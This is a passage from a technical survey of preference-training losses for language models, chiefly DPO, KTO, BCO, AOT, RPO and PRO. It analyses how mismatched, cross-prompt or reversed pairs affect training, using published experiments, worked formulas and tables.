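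They compare these with two more familiar datasets, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. One uses two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, and the other uses existing answers from other models. All four datasets use the same prompts. The next table shows the share of distinct tokens that the two answers have in common and the average change on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, over 18 epochs of plain DPO.

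| Dataset | Tokens in common | Change, June 2024 questions | Change, August 2024 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLAIR | 43% | −1.68 | +2.77 |
| Stronger Preferred | 24% | −6.94 | −4.40 |
| Judge, the model's own answers | 39% | +0.56 | +2.71 |
| Judge, other models' answers | 18% | −0.74 | +2.85 |

CLAIR beats the ablation by 5.3 points on one set of questions and 7.2 on the other. For both CLAIR and the ablation, the same model produces the rejected answers and GPT-4-turbo produces the chosen ones.

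Supervised training on the fresh answers alone raised the average score by 0.49 and 2.73 points, yet the same answers did harm when DPO contrasted them with the model's own. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the contrastive loss, which can use any difference between the two answers, relevant or not. A fresh GPT-4-turbo answer differs from a Llama answer in layout, tone and length as well as in quality, and across the dataset those stylistic features predict the label almost perfectly. Lightly revising the Llama answer, instead of writing a fresh one, avoids many of these stylistic differences.

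The judged pairs of answers from other models share the fewest tokens, yet under DPO they do about as well as CLAIR, so resemblance alone doesn't explain the results. In those pairs, the chosen and rejected answers both come from several models, so a model's habits are a poor guide to the label. CLAIR's advantage also depends on the loss. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points comes from a loss that anchors each response separately. With DPO, the best CLAIR checkpoint gained only 0.55 points on the same questions, compared with 4.00 for judged pairs of the model's own answers.

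Making the answers in a pair more alike can be harmful, as Razin and colleagues found with pairs of similar refusals. This is compatible with the CLAIR result if the effect depends on whether the answers still differ in the way the developer cares about. In CLAIR, the remaining difference is mostly an improvement to the answer. Two refusals may differ only in ways unrelated to whether the model refuses.

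### A single action or a whole attempt

For an agent, the prompt for each action includes everything that has happened so far. A developer with one good and one bad attempt at a task can pair the two whole attempts, or find a point they share and pair only the actions taken there. In a whole-attempt pair, most of the actions follow different histories, and the preference is spread over many actions that may not have affected the outcome.

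Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, compare the two approaches using the same DPO loss. Their agent, built on Qwen3-VL-32B, does household tasks in a simulator and often leaves a hazard behind, such as a burner left on. When an attempt is unsafe, they return the simulator to the step that caused the problem and have the agent choose again with a hint from GPT-4o. They then delete the hint and pair the safe action with the unsafe one, with the same history for both, to form what they call a *branch pair*.

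The trajectory runs used the same amount of data from the same agent's attempts, but paired a whole safe attempt with a whole unsafe one. In a stricter version, both attempts also had to complete the task. The table gives the proportion of tasks that each agent completed safely.

| Training | Original tasks | Extra object in the scene | Different target object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
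| Supervised, safe actions only | 0.219 | 0.347 | 0.434 |
| DPO on whole attempts | 0.000 | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| DPO on whole attempts, both successful | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.063 |
| DPO on branch pairs | 0.281 | 0.355 | 0.469 |

Training on pairs of whole attempts left the agent about as unsafe as before. In a task that required wiping a dirty plate before putting a peach on it, the trained agent skipped the wiping and finished the task. Requiring both attempts in a pair to succeed made little difference, which counts against the idea that the agent had merely confused safety with failure.

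But the branch pairs contributed less than the bottom row suggests. Lee and colleagues begin their branch-pair run with supervised training on the safe actions, which achieves most of the gain on its own. The agent with only supervised training completed seven of the 32 original test tasks safely, and the branch-pair agent completed nine. The researchers also used those 32 tasks to select checkpoints.

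Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, applies the same idea to customer service. The method compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and pairs the actions at the point where the attempts diverge. Training Qwen3.5-9B on 161 such pairs raised its average reward on 375 tasks from 0.338 to 0.355. The pairs came from attempts at the same set of tasks, and Tang did not run the training on whole-attempt pairs, so the result doesn't measure the advantage of pairing at the divergence point.

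Even here, the two actions don't always follow the same history. Tang first searches for a moment in a successful attempt that resembles the moment of failure. Both moments must involve the same goal and the same entity, such as a customer record, but they need to share only 40% of the known details. The pair then takes its history from the successful attempt and its rejected action from the failed one. The pair is mildly mis-joined, because the rejected action follows a conversation in which the agent never took it. If the search finds nothing, Tang aligns the two conversations message by message, comparing each message's sender and first 50 characters.

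Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TGPO*, report that their method succeeded on 78.6% of a set of 50 shopping tasks, against 72.1% for DPO. Both methods used step-level labels, which the DPO baseline obtained by merging identical states from different attempts into a tree. The gap of 6.5 points therefore reflects other features of TGPO, such as giving more weight to decisions with a large difference in reward. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, cites TGPO for the claim that pairing whole attempts lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, but this comparison did not test whole-attempt pairing.

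The same paper has a better comparison, although it uses KTO, a loss for unpaired examples. Replacing whole-attempt labels with step-level ones raised success from 72.9% to 77.6% on the shopping tasks and from 27.1% to 34.4% on a second benchmark. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to removing contradictions. When an attempt's outcome labels every action in it, the same click in the same state can be labelled right in one attempt and wrong in another. They found such conflicts at rates of 27% and 39% in the two datasets. These figures support labelling actions individually, but they don't measure any harm from pairing whole attempts under DPO.

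### Rejected responses that are off topic

When the rejected response in a pair was written for a different prompt, the model can distinguish the two responses without learning anything about quality. The loss on the pair then becomes small, and so does the pair's weight in the gradient.

Suppose the chosen and rejected gradients both have length 1. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, as in the summaries that Yuan and colleagues studied, the squared distance between them is 0.4. If the rejected response is off topic and the cosine similarity is 0, the squared distance is 2. The margin on the mis-joined pair therefore grows five times as fast at first. If the gradients stay fixed and the steps are small, the mis-joined pair's weight drops from 0.50 to 0.10 in the time the correct pair's weight takes to drop to 0.31, also from 0.50.

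By then the model has learnt to prefer "Canberra" to "Six" and the pair adds little to the gradient, although nothing has pushed "Sydney" down directly. In a large dataset the gradient weights could fall even faster, because a single feature, whether a response addresses the prompt, would separate the two sides of every such pair. Wang and colleagues' shuffle doesn't test this prediction, because both responses in each of its pairs are off topic.

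Off-topic responses can be useful when a developer adds pairs containing them to the correct pairs, rather than replacing the correct pairs. Tianqi Liu, Wei Xiong and colleagues did this in *RRM* (2024) to train separate reward models. A reward model can learn to favour long or neatly formatted answers regardless of the prompt. To discourage this, they added pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt, and pairs in which two answers to other prompts tie. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%.

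The ties, like the shuffled pairs of Wang and colleagues, put two answers under an unrelated prompt. A tie teaches the reward model that neither answer deserves a higher score for that prompt, whereas a shuffled pair still labels one answer as better and so teaches a preference that does not depend on the prompt.

The recipe could backfire if applied unchanged to DPO. In *RRM*, even an originally rejected answer beats an off-topic one, so "Sydney" would be the chosen response in a pair with "Six". A reward model can give "Sydney" a middling score, but DPO would use this pair to push its likelihood up. At the start of training, when every pair has the same weight, one such pair would exactly cancel the downward push from the pair in which "Sydney" loses to the correct answer, and two would produce a net upward push. "Sydney" could then become more likely even though every label in the new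 data is correct.

### Reversed labels and the quality of the answers

Reversed pairs do a different kind of damage, because they contradict the correct pairs. Suppose the same preference appears in many examples, and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them have their labels swapped. If the judges would otherwise always agree, the loss is lowest at a margin of

$$m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

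That margin is 2.2 with 10% of the labels swapped, and only 0.4 with 40%. At 50% it is zero, and beyond that the model learns to prefer the worse answer. Mis-joined pairs don't limit the margin in this way. If 10% of the examples had "Six" in place of "Sydney", the remaining 90% would still all rank "Canberra" above "Sydney", and no example would rank them the other way.

The formula also implies that a response labelled "rejected" can gain on its partner without harm. In the swapped 10% of pairs, the logged margin would settle at −2.2, but the response labelled "rejected" is really the better one, so the model is right to favour it. The average logged margin over the whole dataset would still be positive, at about 1.8.

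Reversed preferences can do substantial harm. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler added controlled amounts of noise to preference labels and found that 10 percentage points more noise could lower the trained model's win rate by 30 points. That result concerns wrong judgements about properly matched answers, so it does not estimate the harm from a shuffled column.

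A mismatch can also change the quality of the responses, which has its own effect on training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that DPO's performance depends largely on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on that of the rejected ones. It also argues that a larger contrast between chosen and rejected responses helps mainly because it tends to come with better chosen responses.

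If this carries over to mis-joined pairs, a response to the wrong question should do far more harm on the chosen side than on the rejected side, which fits the example of rewarding the answer "Eight" to a question about a capital city. This is only a guess, because a poor answer to the right question still teaches the model something that an answer to another question doesn't.

The quality of the chosen responses alone doesn't easily explain the CLAIR ablation. Supervised training on the revisions changed the average score by only −0.91 and +0.92 points, so by that measure the fresh GPT-4-turbo answers were the better training material. But DPO did much worse with the fresh answers, so good chosen responses may be necessary but weren't enough here.

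### What the logged rewards looked like

Most of the results above are benchmark scores, but a few runs also include measurements of the chosen and rejected likelihoods. In Wang and colleagues' forward-only run, the average implicit reward of the rejected responses had fallen to −8.83 by step 60. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is a drop of about 88 in log-likelihood. By step 100, the chosen reward was also negative. Adding the matched reverse pairs kept the chosen reward positive and reduced the fall in the rejected reward, as one would expect when some responses are chosen in one pair and rejected in another.

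Tang lists the chosen reward and the margin for three of the study's 16 configurations. Subtracting the margin from the chosen reward gives the rejected reward.

| Configuration | Chosen reward | Margin | Rejected reward | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | −2.80 | The version Tang deployed |
| 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | −4.21 | Banking performance collapsed |
| 150 steps, higher learning rate and lower $\beta$ | −1.16 | 5.05 | −6.21 | Severe forgetting in airline and retail tasks |

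The rejected likelihood fell in all three, and the agent got worse as the margin grew. Tang found that a positive chosen reward was the most useful sign of a healthy run. An earlier version of the training data left out the planning instructions that the agent received in use, and training on it lowered the average reward from 0.349 to 0.296. Both actions in a pair had the same prompt, but it differed from the one the agent later received, so a comparison within the training pairs wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

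The curves can also look similar for good and bad pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. The curves for CLAIR and Stronger Preferred looked very similar, even though their average benchmark scores differed by more than five points. Under DPO, the implicit rewards on all four datasets were relatively high early in training and low later, so looking only at the early part of a run could mislead someone about where the rejected curve was heading.

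In all these logged runs, both responses in a pair share a prompt. Lee and colleagues come closer to cross-prompt pairing in their whole-attempt runs, since each action keeps its own history, but they compare task outcomes. None of these experiments logs the likelihood of rejected responses under deliberate cross-prompt pairing, so they can't show whether such pairs make it rise.

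## Experiments with losses that accept unpaired examples

Developers who have good and bad answers but no pairs can use alternatives to shuffling them into pairs for DPO. Losses proposed since 2024 judge each answer separately or choose its comparison partners during training. They work well on datasets made by splitting up pairs, where good and bad answers still come from the same prompts. The tests provide much less evidence about data in which good and bad answers come from different prompts, and most of the losses have the same weakness there as DPO on shuffled pairs.

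### KTO and its shared baseline

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label saying whether an answer is desirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Here the reference point is a baseline $b$ that all the examples in a batch share. The loss on one example is

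$$\lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\hat r(x, y) - b)\big] \;\text{ if } y \text{ is good}, \qquad \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(b - \hat r(x, y))\big] \;\text{ if } y \text{ is bad},$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward and the constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count. In theory, $b$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model.

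Computing that divergence would mean sampling from the model at every step, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it from mismatched questions and answers, which it makes by shifting the answers in a batch by one row. "Eight" might then follow the question about Australia, and "Canberra" the question about spiders. KTO averages the log-ratios of these mismatched answers and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched answers because people have often picked them for being unusually good or bad.

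If training makes every answer more likely, the answers paired with the wrong prompts also become more likely, which raises the baseline, and the good examples gain little. But KTO doesn't differentiate through the baseline, so the baseline changes the size of each example's gradient but not its direction.

An example's gradient gets the most weight when its implicit reward is close to the baseline. Apart from the factors $\beta$ and $\lambda$, the weight is $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the implicit reward minus the baseline. The table shows the weights for a bad answer whose likelihood has risen. The DPO column assumes that this answer is paired with a chosen answer whose implicit reward equals the baseline.

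| Bad answer's implicit reward, relative to the baseline | KTO weight | DPO pair weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

As the likelihood of a rejected answer rises, DPO's gradient against it grows, while KTO's eventually shrinks towards zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues see KTO's behaviour as a possible advantage, because an example that stays hard to fit may be mislabelled. They also acknowledge that KTO can fail to learn from examples that are hard but correctly labelled. For someone worried about rising rejected likelihoods, this drawback looks more serious than the benefit.

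KTO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, the implicit rewards of both good and bad examples fall.

### One response per prompt

Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one response for each prompt to check that KTO wasn't benefiting from pairs. They trained a supervised version of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table gives scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and varied reasoning (BBH).

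| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 30.1 | 44.1 |
| KTO, both responses | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 49.9 |
| KTO, baseline removed | 58.5 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 49.0 |
| KTO with the curve $\log \sigma$ | 58.3 | 42.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |

With half the data and no pairs, KTO still clearly beat DPO on GSM8K and BBH and roughly matched it on the other two. Most of the lead over DPO disappears in the last row's run, which still scores each example separately against the shared baseline but uses DPO's logarithmic curve, so extreme examples keep their full weight. This suggests that, on these benchmarks, KTO gains mainly from ignoring extreme examples and that doing without pairs contributes little.

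A similar test on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, kept only one response per prompt for KTO, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's own in 63% of cases, compared with 60% for DPO and 65% for KTO with all the responses. Each figure has a 90% confidence interval of almost 4 points either way, so the test shows that KTO can match DPO with this smaller dataset, but not that it's better.

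Ethayarajh and colleagues also discarded 90% of the good examples when training Llama-7B. They compensated by setting the weight on good examples, $\lambda_D$, to 13.33 and the weight on bad ones, $\lambda_U$, to 1. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full data. As a rule of thumb, they suggest giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones.

These experiments are good tests of whether a response needs to be paired with another. But when responses are dropped from a paired dataset, the remaining good responses still answer much the same mix of prompts as the bad ones, unless the selection favours certain topics.

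### A classifier with a movable threshold

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that separates good answers from bad ones. Its loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log \sigma(\delta - \hat r)\big],$$

where the threshold $\delta$, which they call a reward shift, is halfway between the average implicit reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones.

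This loss has a neat relationship to DPO's. Take a good answer with implicit reward $a$ and a bad one with implicit reward $c$. Multiplying out shows that

$$\big(1 + e^{-(a - \delta)}\big)\big(1 + e^{-(\delta - c)}\big) > 1 + e^{-(a - c)},$$

because the left side contains the whole right side plus two positive terms. Taking logarithms, the two separate losses always add up to more than the DPO loss on the pair. If good and bad answers come from the same prompts, a low BCO loss therefore guarantees a low DPO loss on the correct pairs, even if nobody knows which answers belong together.

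The threshold controls how loose the guarantee is. With $a = 2$ and $c = 1$, the DPO loss is 0.31. The two separate losses add up to 1.44 with a threshold of zero and 0.95 with a threshold at the midpoint, 1.5, which is the best choice for that pair.

Moving the threshold $\delta$ away from zero can remove BCO's correction for likelihood displacement. With $\delta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, BCO gives the same gradient weights as DIL-BCE, the loss Chen, Wu and colleagues used to counter displacement. In the earlier example, where the chosen response has fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 2, those weights are 0.73 for the chosen response and 0.12 for the rejected one. Moving the threshold to the midpoint changes both to 0.38, so the chosen response no longer gets more weight.

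Adding a constant to every implicit reward in a dataset also moves the threshold by that constant and leaves the loss unchanged. BCO with a moving threshold can therefore leave a general rise or fall in likelihood unpenalised, much as DPO does.

### Matching answers by rank

AOT (Alignment via Optimal Transport) goes back to pairs but chooses the partners itself. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, sort the implicit rewards of the good answers in a batch, sort those of the bad answers, and compare the two lists rank by rank. For a batch with $n$ of each, the loss is

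$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\hat r_w^{(i)} - \hat r_l^{(i)}\big),$$

where $(i)$ marks the $i$-th smallest value in each list. The aim is *stochastic dominance*, which holds when the good answers are ahead at every rank. No other matching gives a lower loss for the same set of values, because the logistic loss is convex.

Suppose three chosen answers have implicit rewards of 3, 1 and −1, and three rejected answers have 2, 0 and −2. Every way of pairing them gives an average margin of 1, but the pairwise loss depends on which answers are paired.

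| Pairing | Margins | Average loss | Weight pushing down the rejected answer at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By rank | 1, 1, 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| At random (average of all six pairings) | from −3 to 5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| In opposite order | 5, 1, −3 | 1.12 | 0.95 |

Random pairing sometimes matches a chosen answer whose likelihood has fallen with a rejected one whose likelihood has risen, and the loss then pushes hard on both. Sorting avoids these extreme pairs, which makes training smoother. But it also pairs the rejected answer that has risen most with the highest-ranked chosen answer in the batch, so the loss pushes that rejected answer down only weakly as long as the chosen one is ahead. If the correct partner of the rejected answer at 2 is the chosen answer at −1, their true margin is −3, and AOT cannot detect this.

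Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, a model derived from Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback. The dataset is paired, but the unpaired version of AOT does not use the pairing. They repeated training and evaluation four times, and Llama-3-70B judged the answers to the AlpacaEval prompts.

| Method | Average AlpacaEval score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | 28.8 | – |
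| KTO | 33.8 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 39.2 | 2.4 |
| AOT, paired version | 46.8 | 1.5 |
| AOT, unpaired version | 48.1 | 0.4 |

On this dataset, unpaired AOT amounts to DPO on cross-prompt pairs. Each answer keeps its own prompt and the logistic curve is the same, so the methods differ only in which answers they pair. Training on cross-prompt pairs scored nine points higher than training on same-prompt pairs. Unpaired AOT also beat DPO on AlpacaEval with the four other base models that Melnyk and colleagues tried. The methods scored similarly on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

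Sorting seems a likelier cause of this gain than unpairing, because the paired version of AOT, which keeps each pair's two answers together and sorts the gaps between them, improved on DPO by nearly as much. The code adds the sort to a standard DPO trainer, which loads both answers to a prompt together, so the chosen and rejected answers in each batch come from the same prompts. This is the mildest form of cross-prompt pairing, and the one that leaves the gradient of the first training step unchanged.

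Melnyk and colleagues also used two datasets with one response per prompt. They labelled each response good or bad according to whether the total of its quality ratings was above the median. They compared AOT only with KTO, since DPO can't use such data directly. On HelpSteer, a set of about 35,000 rated answers, the two methods were almost level, with 45.6 for AOT and 45.0 for KTO on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On more than 300,000 answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, AOT scored 56.3 and KTO 43.5 on the same test, but KTO was slightly ahead in mathematics. These experiments come closer to using naturally unpaired data, but they lack a paired baseline, so they can't show how much performance is lost without pairs.

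### Contrasts weighted by prompt similarity

Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) compares every good answer in a batch with every bad one. Yin and colleagues scale each comparison by a weight $\omega_{ij}$ and average the loss over all the cells of the matrix:

$$-\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \sigma\Big(\omega_{ij}\,\big[\hat r_{w,i} - \hat r_{l,j}\big]\Big).$$

Here $M$ and $N$ are the numbers of good and bad answers. In the main version, a small language model turns each prompt into a vector, and $\omega_{ij}$ grows with the cosine similarity of the two prompts' vectors. The weights for each good answer add up to one. A temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights rise with similarity.

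They compared the weightings on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, using Mistral-7B. GPT-4 judged each model's answers to 256 test prompts against the dataset's preferred answers. The counts below are the published percentages multiplied by 256.

| Method | Win rate | Wins out of 256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 72.3% | 185 |
| RPO, all comparisons weighted equally | 68.4% | 175 |
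| RPO, 0.8 of the weight on the correct pair | 69.9% | 179 |
| RPO, weighted by similarity, unpaired data | 75.0% | 192 |
| RPO, weighted by similarity, paired data | 78.5% | 201 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that only answers to related prompts make useful contrasts. The sample is too small to support this firmly. A win rate near 72% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, so contrasting answers to unrelated prompts may have done no harm compared with DPO, and the unpaired version's lead of seven wins may be chance. The 26-win gap between equal weights and similarity weights on paired data is less likely to be chance.

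Even that gap has a simpler explanation in how the weights scale the margins. The weights sit inside the logistic function, so with eight answers per side, equal weighting divides every margin by eight, much like cutting $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.0125. Similarity weighting shrinks the correct pair's margin far less. At $\tau = 0.5$, if the other seven prompts are unrelated, the correct pair has about half the total weight and each of the others has about 7%. Paired RPO is then largely DPO with some weak cross-prompt comparisons added.

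For the unpaired runs, Yin and colleagues split the pairs, shuffled the answers, and drew good and bad ones separately. An answer's original partner is then usually in another batch, so the comparisons within a batch get nearly equal weights. At their temperature of 0.75, a comparison between answers whose prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.3 gets only 1.5 times the weight of one whose prompts have a similarity of zero. If comparing answers to unrelated prompts did harm, weights this close to equal would probably do little to prevent it.

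The unpaired version's results also vary between models. On the same dialogue data, its win rate was 61.3% with LLaMA2-7B, compared with 63.7% for DPO. With LLaMA2-13B, it was 70.3%, compared with 63.3% for DPO. On summarisation, the unpaired version scored slightly higher than its paired counterpart, at 50.4% to 50.0%. Together with the AOT runs, these experiments suggest that DPO-style training can still work when it contrasts responses to different prompts, if the chosen and rejected responses draw on the same set of prompts. They don't suggest that this contrast reliably helps or hurts.

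### Fixing the absolute likelihoods

DPO's loss determines how the likelihoods of the two responses compare, but not how likely each response is. Guo and colleagues call this *likelihood underdetermination*. They decompose the DPO loss and trace the problem to a regulariser that doesn't use preference labels. In its full form, the regulariser compares all possible responses with each other and treats every comparison as a tie, which keeps the model near the reference. Ordinary DPO evaluates it only on the two responses in each pair.

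Their method, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), restores the missing comparisons cheaply by treating all the unlabelled answers to a prompt as one large "hyper response". For one prompt, the loss is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[s(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2}\Big[D\big(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2)\big)\Big], \qquad D(m) = -\tfrac12 \log\big[4\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\big].$$

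With good/bad labels, the score $s(y)$ is the answer's label minus the average label. The penalty $D$ is zero for a tie and grows in either direction away from it, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength. The average in the second term includes the hyper response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled answers.

A long answer has a tiny probability, so the hyper response has a probability of almost one under both models and an implicit reward of almost zero. Comparing labelled answers with it therefore anchors their implicit rewards near zero. The three earlier pairs with a margin of 2 all had the same DPO loss. The two extra penalties add up to 0.24 for the pair at 1 and −1, but to 2.67 for each of the pairs at −3 and −5 and at 5 and 3. The first pair now has a lower loss than the other two, which still have the same loss as each other.

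Guo and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, every answer with a negative score loses likelihood relative to the unlabelled answers, and every answer with a positive score gains. The proof assumes a model that can set each probability freely. A real model shares parameters between answers, so the result describes the loss's ideal solution and doesn't rule out a rise in the likelihood of a rejected response.

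One experiment tested PRO under extreme imbalance by training Pythia-6.9B on the same dialogue dataset with 99% of the good answers removed, which left one for every hundred bad ones. DeepSeek-V3 judged the trained models' answers against the dataset's preferred ones. With settings tuned on balanced data, PRO won only 5.6% of comparisons and KTO 22.6%, and both models produced repetitive, meaningless text. Raising $\beta$ tenfold or a hundredfold didn't fix this, but raising PRO's $\alpha$ from 2.5 to 17.5 did, and increased its win rate to 57.2%, compared with 53.4% on the full data.

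With the imbalance reversed, both methods worked without special tuning, with PRO scoring 48.9% and KTO 48.3%. So a surplus of bad answers is riskier than a surplus of good ones. A plausible reason is that lowering the likelihood of many bad answers doesn't specify what should replace them, whereas raising the likelihood of good ones does.

PRO's score rebalances the data automatically if the average label is taken over the whole dataset. With labels of ½ and −½, the rare good answer then scores 0.99 and each bad answer −0.01. With KTO, the developer must set the weights by hand, and the rule of thumb would make $\lambda_D$ 100 to 150 times $\lambda_U$. KTO's failure is weaker evidence against the method if its weights were not set this way.

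The 2025 experiments suggest that training with a loss that accepts unpaired examples can still make answers longer and worse. Guo and colleagues found that over a run with $\beta = 0.1$, KTO's average answer grew from 114 to 236 tokens and its win rate dropped by 6.6 points. By contrast, Ethayarajh and colleagues had earlier reported that KTO kept answers at roughly their original length, whereas DPO without prior supervised training made them much longer.

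### DPO against KTO

Early results suggested that KTO could replace DPO even on paired data. In later comparisons, which method performs better depends on the model, the benchmark and $\beta$.

| Comparison | Measure | DPO | KTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yin and colleagues, LLaMA2-13B | Dialogue win rate | 63.3% | 71.5% |
| Yin and colleagues, Mistral-7B, $\beta = 0.1$ | Dialogue win rate | 72.3% | 61.1% |
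| Yin and colleagues, Mistral-7B, $\beta = 0.8$ | Dialogue win rate | 58.6% | 63.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 18.4% | 17.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, Mistral-7B | ARC (science questions) | 61.8% | 55.4% |
| Guo and colleagues, Mistral-7B | IFEval (instruction-following) | 19.2% | 25.7% |
| Guo and colleagues, Mistral-7B | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 5.52 | 5.98 |

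In the rows from Yin and colleagues, DPO scores 11 points higher at one value of $\beta$ and 5 points lower at another, with the same model and data, so a fixed setting can easily decide the result. Guo and colleagues reduced this problem by trying several values for each method and reporting the best score on each benchmark. DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2, ARC and TruthfulQA, and KTO scored higher on the other three.

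Their own method offers a cleaner test of what pairs contribute, because it has versions for paired labels and for good/bad labels. On the same UltraFeedback data, the two versions scored 20.2% and 20.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and both scored 6.06 on MT-Bench. Removing the information about which answers belonged together therefore made almost no difference. However, every prompt still had both a good and a bad answer, so this is again an easy case for unpaired training.

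Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expect DPO to do better when the preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, since KTO may then ignore examples it should learn from. For noisy data, they point out that DPO's optimal model can, in the worst case, favour the minority's choice. If 60% of judges prefer one answer and 40% the other, and $\beta = 0.1$, this happens only if the reference model already makes the minority's choice at least 58 times as likely as the majority's. It's debatable whether this counts as a failure, since DPO has still moved the odds towards the majority's choice by a factor of 58. It stops there because the objective penalises drift from the reference model.

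### When good and bad answers have different prompts

Treating examples separately does not remove the problem of mismatched prompts in any of these losses. At the start of training, all implicit rewards and baselines are zero. With equal numbers of good and bad answers and equal class weights, KTO, BCO and AOT therefore take their first full-dataset gradient step in the direction $F^+ - F^-$, the average good gradient minus the average bad one. So does RPO with equal weights. This follows from their formulas, and a DPO step on shuffled cross-prompt pairs has the same direction.

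The bad answers therefore also become more likely on average under the same conditions, though KTO's recommended class weights can slightly lower the threshold for this. If the good examples have 1.33 times the total weight of the bad ones, as in the Llama-7B run, the bad answers become more likely on average once $F^+ \cdot F^-$ exceeds $0.75\,|F^-|^2$ instead of $|F^-|^2$.

BCO is the only one of these methods that explicitly corrects for differences between the prompts in the good and bad sets. Jung and colleagues train a separate classifier to predict from the prompt alone which set an example comes from, then give more weight to bad examples whose prompts look typical of the good set. RPO's similarity weights happen to have a similar effect, since a bad answer gets more weight if its prompt resembles those of many good answers.

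We can compare the corrections using the earlier example, in which all coding answers share a gradient component of 4. We assume that 80% of the good answers and 50% of the bad ones are about coding, and the rest are casual chat. An ideal prompt classifier would weight bad coding answers by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and bad chat answers by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. For RPO, we assume that prompts on the same topic have a cosine similarity 0.5 higher than prompts on different topics, with $\tau = 0.75$. The table gives the change in log-likelihood after the first step, up to a common factor in each row.

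| Method | Good code | Bad code | Good chat | Bad chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | +6.8 | +2.8 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| RPO's similarity weights | +5.3 | +1.3 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| BCO's prompt weights | +2.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |

Without a correction, bad coding answers become more likely even though every label is correct and the loss uses no pairs. RPO's weights reduce this increase, and ideal BCO weights eliminate it. If the bad set contains no coding prompts, even BCO's weights don't help, because the set has no coding examples to weight more heavily.

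Unpaired losses also depend on what the raters meant by "good". If they grade answers on an absolute scale with a cut-off of 0.5, both answers to prompt A in the earlier example (rewards 1.0 and 0.8) are good and both answers to prompt B (0.2 and 0.0) are bad. An unpaired loss is then reduced by raising the likelihood of the worse answer to A and lowering that of the better answer to B, and the labels don't show which answer to either prompt is better. The median cut-off that Melnyk and colleagues used can produce such labels when some prompts are harder than others.

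DPO avoids the problem if someone has directly compared the two answers to each prompt. A comparison can show which of two good or two bad answers is better, so paired data remain valuable when most of a model's answers to a prompt would get the same grade.

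## Pairing errors found in datasets and training software

Recent audits of preference data mostly look at label errors, where the response marked "rejected" may be the better one. None of the audits, code or forum discussions below traces a rise in the likelihood of rejected responses to a cross-prompt or mis-joined pair. This is only weak evidence that such pairs don't cause the rise, because none of these sources includes likelihood curves from before and after a repair. Some training code can turn a mismatched row into a mis-joined pair without any warning.

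### Labels that a reward model disputes

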